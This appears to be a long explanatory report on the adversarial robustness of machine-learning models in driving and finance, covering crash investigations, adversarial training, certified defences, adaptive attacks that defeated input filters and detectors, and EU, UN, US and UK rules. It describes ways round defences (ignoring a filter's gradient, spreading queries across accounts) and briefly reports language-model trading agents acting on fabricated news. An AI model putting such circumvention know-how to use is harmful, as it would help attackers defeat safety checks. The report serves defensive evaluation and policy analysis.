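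Attackers can also optimise an attack without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a criminal could make random changes to a file, test each version and keep the best. The Square Attack on images uses the same principle. Some criminals may have used a search like this, even if none has computed a gradient.

AI also reduces the skill an attack requires. Swearingen spent about a year and 31 million tests developing a model that learns from failed patterns, and he says it now produces new patterns every minute. Once such a tool exists, people can use it without understanding it. Deepfakes have already made impersonation easier in this way. There is no comparable evidence that criminals use pattern generators against cars or banks. But Berlin argued in 2022 that good attack tools cost too much to build, and that argument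 is weaker if software can do more of the building.

### Driving failures with no attacker

Official records of automated driving include failures in glare, floods and roadworks. The most serious investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that relies only on cameras. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal.

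In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions such as glare had impaired its cameras' view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In some of them, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). It was still open in July, when the regulator described glare, fog and dust as "relatively common" in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The regulator also asked Tesla how far its cars had driven each month with FSD on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes.

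These crashes are evidence of brittleness only if the cameras recorded enough for a person to see the danger. If glare or dust completely hid the vehicle ahead, no recognition model could have found it. In either case, the software should have detected that visibility was poor, and NHTSA is investigating its failure to do so.

Some failures that look like recognition errors had other causes. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software recognized the hazard but chose the wrong response. The Next Web (2026) reported that the car was in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

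A second recall, in July 2026, may involve both kinds of error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter motorway construction zones at speed, possibly because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

A human made the decisive mistake when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus, which was picking up children, and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and no crash occurred.

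CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* that by early December 2025 the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents in which Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses. Waymo had identified a software problem that contributed to them and said its updates of 17 November had improved the cars' performance. It then recalled 3,067 vehicles. The January incident happened after the recall, so correcting the software had not removed the risk from the process as a whole.

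None of these official accounts mentions an attacker. They show that automated vehicles can fail in conditions that human drivers meet regularly, but they give no estimate of how often an attack would succeed. Unlike glare or dust, an attack can be chosen to exploit a particular model, so a car that handled both conditions well could still misread a sign designed to fool it.

### A pricing model in a changing market

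Financial models can also cause losses without an attack, when conditions change. Zillow, a US property website, used pricing models to help it buy houses, which it resold some months later. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. It told shareholders that it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for, and that prices were far harder to forecast than it had anticipated.

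This was at least partly a case of distribution shift, because the models were trained on past sales and the pandemic had made the housing market unusually volatile. But managers had decided how many houses to buy and how aggressively to bid, so the models did not cause the whole loss.

Sellers could have added to the loss without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model overvalues half of all houses by $10,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Its average error is zero. But if owners accept only the offers that are too high, the company overpays by $10,000 for every house it buys.

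## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training makes image models harder to fool, but the best model on the main public leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of its test photographs under attack. Robust models also misclassify ordinary photographs more often than standard models do. Mathematical guarantees exist only for very small changes to the input. Many detectors and input filters failed once attackers adapted to them. Protections outside the model, such as limits on what a car or a trading program may do, can limit the harm from errors the model still makes, but researchers have measured these protections much less.

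### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's task, which is to find the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The minimum outside is the trainer's task, which is to choose parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can solve either part exactly, so training alternates between them:

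1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each, within the budget.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run projected gradient descent on the images. Bartoldson and colleagues took ten steps of up to 2/255 per colour value, with a total budget of 8/255.
3. Keep the attacked images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack it afresh, because the new parameters have changed which attacks work.

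The ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Training also protects the model mainly against the kind of change it was trained on, which is why lending models trained on gradient attacks did not resist salt-and-pepper noise.

Many teams use a variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the ordinary image to a penalty, weighted by β, for changing the answer under attack. Raising β does not always increase robustness. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 on one network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

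### The best robust accuracy and its price

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes versions of projected gradient descent and the Square Attack. Its best entry for CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255, a network from Bartoldson's team, correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary photographs and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first in June 2026, and a month later Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary photographs and 42.66% under attack.

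How much ordinary accuracy the robust model loses depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The leaderboard's own undefended network scores 94.78% on CIFAR-10, only about one percentage point more than the robust model. But the best undefended classifier that Bunzel found scores 99.5%, and the robust model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes as that classifier on ordinary photographs.

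Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the difference was 8.5 points. Across the whole benchmark, about half of these matches are approximate, because nobody had published a score for an undefended network of exactly the same design.

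These figures allow a more realistic version of the cost comparison by Raff's group. Suppose a firm can choose between the 99.5% model, which every attack fools, and the best robust one. If attacks make up a share $p$ of inputs and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if

$$0.7371\,p > (0.9950 - 0.9368)(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 7.3\%.$$

Few systems probably face attacks that often, so a robust model usually pays only where attacks do much more harm than ordinary mistakes.

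### What larger models and more data have added

The network that Mądry's group published in 2018 scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard. Much of the improvement since then comes from training on AI-generated images. The best entry was trained on 300 million of them, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of artificial images in the training data. A network trained only on real photographs was 77.16% accurate without an attack and 56.85% accurate under a 40-step attack. When nine-tenths of the training images were artificial, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. More data improved both kinds of accuracy, which suggests that part of the usual trade-off between them comes from having too few examples.

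Larger models and longer training also help. In the same study, a larger network raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, and training the original network three times as long raised it to 72.52%. A large network trained five times as long reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% ordinary accuracy, both higher than the best leaderboard entry's figures.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the best earlier model. The team trained first on small images with weaker attacks, and used full-size images and stronger attacks only in a short final stage. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as for the earlier model, but would otherwise have taken about 250 times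 as much. The model was trained only against $L_\infty$ changes, but it also resisted $L_2$ changes better than earlier models.

Scale does less for models without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. The attacks were masks, noise and other corruptions, which are an easier test than an optimised attack would be.

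Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of training runs to predict how far scale could go. With high-quality artificial images, the loss followed a curve of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. The curve implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best model took just over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion, and a better training method could make it obsolete.

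The test itself may partly explain the levelling-off. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, and often could not name the original object either. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else. Such images do not fit the usual definition of an adversarial example. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, and the estimate for people is 96.46%. That estimate assumes that people would correctly identify every image that the model did, and the attacks were not designed to fool people.

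### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can show only that four particular attacks failed. *Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee against every attack below a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, add random noise to many copies of the input, and let the copies vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

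Each number in the input receives its own noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the winning label, and an attacker then moves the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies move with it, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change arbitrarily fast. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the winning label keeps a share of

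$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means that $\|\delta\|_2$ must be smaller than the *certified radius*

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 could reduce the winning share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of size 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

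Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the owner estimates a cautious lower limit from a sample of noisy copies of the image. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the rule that the model gives no guarantee unless this limit is above one half. Large guarantees need many copies. If all of 100 copies get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 with the same noise. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.23, but the classifier has to run 1,000 times for one image.

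The noise also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of photographs, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Newer versions clean up the noisy copies with an image generator so that a powerful ready-made classifier can vote on them. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that raising the number of votes from one to five increased certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

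A radius of 0.64 is small. If an attacker changes all 3,072 colour values of a small photograph equally, the radius covers changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value, roughly a third of the usual budget. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the limit for each value is less than half the smallest step that an image file can record.

A sticker is far outside this range. Turning 50 by 50 pixels from white to black changes 7,500 colour values by 1 each, which is a change of size $\sqrt{7500}$, or about 87. A false headline has no meaningful distance in pixels. A guarantee of this kind also establishes only that similar inputs get the same answer, not that a headline is true.

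Networks built for formal proofs also lose much of their accuracy on ordinary photographs. One of them on RobustBench classifies only 44.73% correctly. Its proven accuracy against every change within 8/255 is 32.24%, and its accuracy under the best attacks is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that withstand those attacks.

### Why many detectors and filters failed

Many proposed defences leave the model unchanged and instead clean up its inputs or try to detect suspicious ones. Cohen and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Athalye and others, note that stronger attacks later broke most such defences that had no proof of robustness. A common reason is that the defence disrupts the gradient attackers use to find adversarial examples, but the examples still exist.

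One defence is a filter that rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1). A pixel with a value of 0.52 becomes white, and a tiny change to it doesn't alter the result, so the filter's slope is zero there and an ordinary gradient attack gets stuck. But lowering the pixel by 0.03 turns it black, so the filter enlarges a change of 0.03 into a change of 1. An attacker who knows about the filter can run it as usual but ignore it when computing the gradient, which restores a useful direction. Against a random filter, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Against a detector, the attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and look for an input that fools both the model and the detector.

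The leaderboard shows how much such *adaptive attacks* can lower a defence's score. An add-on called MeanSparse appeared to raise the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that worked around the add-on's gradient cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the score without it. Bunzel's comparison still uses the higher figure. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked the model it was built on and transferred the resulting adversarial examples. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 kept at most 1.35% robust accuracy even under the standard AutoAttack.

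Detectors that use explanations of the model have a similar history. A 2018 method called AmI finds the neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to eyes, noses and mouths, strengthens them and weakens the rest. If the altered network identifies a different person, AmI flags the photograph, because the first answer probably relied on something other than the face. When Ma and Ye (2025) reran AmI with its default settings in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, it detected 19% of attacks in one test, compared with the published 97%. They could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different strength setting for most kinds of attack, and a defender does not know in advance which kind will be used.

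The original test contained only adversarial examples, so it could not measure false alarms. Ma and Ye made 6,705 altered photographs with a strong attack and tuned AmI to catch them. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that had not. Some users might want an alarm about a failed attack, but a detector that flags 93% of altered photographs may also flag most untouched ones, which this test did not include. Results also varied with the operating system and software library, although that comparison used only a handful of photographs.

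A sound evaluation therefore needs several things:

- The evaluators state the budget and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- They combine different attacks, including one without gradients and one transferred from a similar model.
- They design at least one attack for this particular defence and run it until more steps stop helping.
- They check that a larger budget never makes the model look safer, as happened with one of the credit models, because this is a sign that the search is failing.
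- They report false alarms and ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs.

RobustBench excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation when they are used, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It also invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks on its entries. Thorough tests take a lot of computation, and shortcuts overstate robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used fewer attacks and a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point too high.

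### Protection outside the model

Most research examines a neural network on its own. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues argue for examining the whole system, based on their experience of testing a widely used product. A defence outside the model can reject an answer that conflicts with other evidence, or limit the harm of a wrong one, without having to recognise an adversarial example.

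| Protection | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensors | A false or missing object in one sensor's data | Signs that only cameras can read; attacks that fool all sensors alike | Hardware, and either more false alarms or more missed objects |
| Memory over time | A wrong answer in a few frames | A false sign that the car has already stored | Delay before the car reacts |
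| Limits on actions | Any error that would lead to an extreme action | Harm within the limit, such as a needless stop | Blocks some correct actions |
| Checks on the origin of data | Forged news, altered price feeds, invented incomes | Altered objects on the road; false statements from a genuine source | Delay, and lost speed in trading |
| Rate limits | Searches that need many queries | Attacks built on a surrogate | Inconvenience for heavy users |
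| Human review | Changes that look odd to a person | Plausible lies; anything that needs an answer in milliseconds | Wages, delay and reviewers' own mistakes |

A car with two sensors has to trade false alarms against missed objects. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each report a phantom obstacle in 1% of scenes and miss a real one in 1%, independently. A car that brakes only if both report an obstacle brakes for a phantom in 0.01% of scenes but misses a real obstacle in 1.99%. If it brakes when either reports one, the two rates swap.

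The more frames a car waits for, the further it travels before it reacts. At 50 km/h, a car that waits for ten frames from a camera taking 20 per second travels about seven metres in that time.

Limits on actions work whatever caused the error. If a trading program may put at most 10% of its money into one share, a false report that leads to a 20% loss on that share costs it at most 2% of its money. The limit also reduces its profit when the report is true. In driving, the GPS rule protected one simulated car from false turns, but the car would have to break that rule if it needed to swerve around a child.

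Rate limits help against only some query-based attacks. At 100 queries a day, the attacker who trained a surrogate with 6,400 queries would need 64 days. The Square Attack needed fewer than 200 queries on undefended networks, so it would typically finish within two days. Returning only the final label, without scores, would slow it more. Neither measure affects an attacker who downloads a public surrogate, and attackers can get around rate limits by spreading queries over many accounts.

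Human review works less well when attacks are rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 90 attacks and 9,999 ordinary payments, so reviewers see about 111 false alarms for every attack. They may start approving payments without looking closely.

Model-level and system-level defences can strengthen each other, but not against every attack. Suppose adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 30% each time a car looks at a sign, and the car has five independent chances to store the sign. The chance of hiding a real sign, which requires the attack to succeed all five times, falls from 59% to 0.2%. The chance of faking a sign falls only from almost 100% to 83%, because one success is enough. The car therefore also needs a second source to check the signs it stores, such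 as a map, although the map will sometimes be out of date at roadworks.

### What carmakers and banks can measure

Carmakers can judge a single answer more easily, because an engineer can see at once whether the sign was a stop sign. They can also run the same simulated drive with and without a defence and count the collisions. Real crashes are much harder to use as evidence because they are rare. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10 million miles, a standard statistical rule requires about 30 million miles of driving without a failure.

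Card fraud is common enough to measure quickly. The European card data used by Fok's group contained 492 frauds in two days. If a new defence cut successful fraud by a fifth, a bank with that much fraud could probably see the difference within a few days of receiving customers' reports. It could also count the honest customers it had declined and estimate the cost of each refusal.

Defences are harder to evaluate for loans than for payments. A default may take months or years, and a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers also have no agreed limit on how much an attacker can change a loan application, comparable to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in image tests, so two lenders could both report 70% robust accuracy against attacks of very different strength. Old records are of limited use to a bank or carmaker because they do not show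 how attackers would respond to a new defence. Either company could instead hire a team to attack the whole system before and after adding the defence, and compare how much time and money each successful attack took.

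## What does the law require banks and carmakers to show about robustness?

Most of the main EU, UN, UK and US rules require companies to manage risks and document how they did so. None of them sets a minimum robust accuracy or lists attacks that a model must withstand. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but as of December 2026 its robustness duties do not yet bind lenders, and they will not apply directly to cars.

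### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

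That wording covers a sticker on a stop sign as well as malicious code. It less clearly covers a dishonest loan applicant, because it describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties" and an applicant has permission to fill in the form. A court might decide that this permission does not extend to false entries.

The Act does not define an appropriate level of robustness. The supplier of a high-risk system must state its accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the system was tested, which Article 13 requires. But neither Article 13 nor Article 15 sets the size of the perturbations to test against, so a supplier could report high robust accuracy against very small changes. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte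 et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis to the people writing the technical standards. Suppliers of credit-scoring systems will check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

### Credit scoring is covered, but fraud detection is not

The Act classifies systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued for consultation in May, interpret this exception broadly. Under the draft, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk even if a lender uses its output to judge creditworthiness. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that detects forged income statements.

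If an applicant fools a fraud detector with an altered bank statement and the false income then goes into a credit model, Article 15 would cover the credit model but not the fraud detector. Yet the credit model may be working correctly on the income it received. Fraud detectors probably face more deliberate attacks than any other model a bank runs. The Commission regulates credit scoring because a score can shut someone out of essential services, so it did not design the category around attacks.

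The category covers only natural persons, so it also excludes loans to companies. The draft guidelines exclude special loans for leisure or travel, and credit for buying securities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties for lenders from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new loans would count as a significant change.

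Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks since January 2025. It requires selected financial firms to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. Testers could include a fraud model in these tests, but the law does not specifically require them to try adversarial examples.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves cars to other laws

A sign-recognition model could easily count as a *safety component*, a part whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list misclassification that leads to hazardous control decisions as one such failure. But only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicles, and Article 15 is not one of them.

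Vehicles instead go through *type approval*, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. Article 107 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Article 109 does the same for the EU's general vehicle-safety rules. Neither article sets a deadline. The 2026 regulation is stricter about industrial machinery. It requires the Commission to write rules that reflect the high-risk requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

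### A hacked computer and a misleading sign

The main cybersecurity law for new cars in Europe is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), whose original version dates from 2021. It requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the threats to each vehicle type and test its protections before approval. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components.

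A hacked braking computer clearly falls within that definition. So does some physical tampering, since the regulation's list of threats includes using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a sign is harder to place because it alters no component of the car, and the camera records the sign accurately before the model misclassifies it. Carmakers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, so an approval authority could ask for sticker tests, but the regulation does not specify them.

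Engineering standards have a similar gap. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a sign in glare, but excludes cybersecurity threats. If a company's safety team treats an altered sign as an attack and its security team treats it as a recognition error, both teams may leave it untested.

The newest UN rules concern the whole task of driving. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 for vehicles that drive themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that it would take effect unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. The other version,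 a global technical regulation, does not bind carmakers until a country writes it into its own law.

Both versions rely heavily on a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and on-road monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

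A safety case concerns how the car drives, whatever causes an error, so it can cover altered signs. A manufacturer might claim that its car stops at junctions even when someone has altered the sign, argue that a map supplies the missing information, and support this with drives past altered signs. But if the manufacturer never lists altered signs as a hazard, the safety case won't contain this evidence unless an assessor notices the omission.

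Incident reporting could also miss altered signs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to describe reportable cyber incidents as threats to a safety-relevant control unit. A misread sign might not qualify, although a resulting crash could be reportable for other reasons. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through companies' internal processes, such as how they manage data and validate models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, individual products would then not need AI tests, and companies would not need new approval when a model changes. Updates would reach cars faster, but an update can also change which attacks work.

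The law relies on the driver to catch the errors of driver-assistance systems. Under the UN rules published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist the driver but do not take over responsibility for the vehicle. A driver may well notice a false speed limit, but has less time to react to sudden braking.

### US vehicle rules

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no regulator approves a design before sale. Those standards include no test of whether a car can read an altered sign. In 2022 the regulator, NHTSA, issued cybersecurity guidance advising manufacturers to consider modified road signs, false LiDAR and radar signals, blinded cameras and inputs that trigger false detections in learned models. The guidance is clearer about adversarial inputs than Regulation 155, but manufacturers are not required to follow it.

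NHTSA can also seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, whether an attacker or bad weather exposed it. But the agency usually acts after failures on the road, as it did with Waymo and the flooded street.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

Bank supervisors use *model risk* to mean the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. From 2011, US supervisors told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to check that models were robust and stable. They warned that a large change in output after a small change in input could be a sign of instability, which is close to a definition of brittleness.

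The usual check, called sensitivity analysis, can still miss an attack. Suppose a credit score depends on 20 fields, and a plausible false entry in any one of them shifts the score by 0.05. An analyst who varies one field at a time never sees a shift larger than 0.05. Someone who can falsify all 20 in the most favourable directions shifts a linear score by

$$20 \times 0.05 = 1.0 .$$

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is explicitly optional. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

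The guidance covers ordinary AI models, such as a neural network that scores loans, but excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore not cover a bank's language-model trading agent, even though such agents acted on fabricated news in most of Wang and Saxena's trials. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about these systems.

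UK supervisors expect more. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has expected larger banks to have someone independent of the developers validate each important model. Under its principles, a bank can count poor explainability as part of a model's complexity, which can lead to closer checks. These checks may be hardest to carry out on models bought from vendors, which firms in the Bank's October 2026 survey said they understood less well. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, which would examine market shocks rather than attacks on credit models.

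### The duty to explain a refusal

Laws that require lenders to explain credit decisions protect applicants from arbitrary or unfair treatment, but complying with them does not show that a model is robust. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually used, even if its model is complicated. Official commentary on the rules suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

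The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how a company used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. UK law gives people refused by a fully automated process the right to receive information, contest the decision and have a human review it.

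The EU court added that it may be enough to tell applicants how different data would have changed the result. Applicants can use that information to correct an error or reduce a debt, but a dishonest applicant can also use it to work out which field to falsify and by how much. This risk does not justify secrecy, because the lender can check the field, but lenders should verify the facts they cite in their explanations. Each explanation also covers only one decision and does not show how easily a combination of small changes could reverse others.

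### What each kind of proof can show

| Proof | Where the rules use it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | UN vehicle rules, bank model validation | Whether a particular attack works | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Documentation | AI Act, model-risk guidance | Whether the company considered attacks | Whether its claims are true |
| Independent review | Type approval, UK model validation | Mistakes the developers overlooked | Weaknesses the reviewer lacks the access or skill to find |
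| Safety case | New UN driving rules | Gaps between a claimed level of safety and the evidence | Hazards missing from the argument |

Testing gives the most direct evidence of robustness, but small tests prove little. In tests by Wang's team, most stickers failed in all three drives past a sign. If the drives were independent, an attack that works with probability $p$ would fail all three times with probability $(1-p)^3$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 63%, so three failures cannot rule out an attack that usually works. To show with 95% confidence that a sticker works less than 1% of the time, a carmaker would need 299 drives in which the sticker failed every time, and the result would cover only that sticker in those conditions.

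A carmaker can make better use of limited tests by combining them with an argument about the system in its safety case. For instance, if the car checks every stop sign against a reliable map, the carmaker needs less evidence about each sticker that could be put on a sign, but the argument then depends on how often the map is wrong.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

There is a reasonable case that existing general rules are enough. General safety duties already cover a car that ignores stop signs, whatever the cause. Banks lose their own money when fraudsters deceive them, so they have a reason to test their models without being told to. Few cases of harm from optimised attacks have been recorded. A fixed legal test could also do harm, because companies would train their models to pass it while attackers switched to other methods. It might also push carmakers towards models that read ordinary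 signs less accurately.

The argument against the current rules is that a company can comply without ever attacking its own model. A US bank can ignore the model-risk guidance. From December 2027, a European lender will have to take appropriate measures, but it can largely decide for itself what is appropriate, and the duty will not cover its fraud detector. A carmaker can pass a cybersecurity assessment that focuses on its computers. The scarcity of recorded harm does not show that the rules are adequate, because the reporting rules may not capture such attacks. A bank also has a weaker financial incentive when it buys a model whose parameters the vendor will not disclose.

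The objections to a pass mark do not apply to a duty to disclose. Regulators could require companies to report which attacks they tried, what budget and access they gave the attacker, and how often the whole system failed. Companies could still choose their own defences, and an assessor could easily see if a company had tried no attacks.
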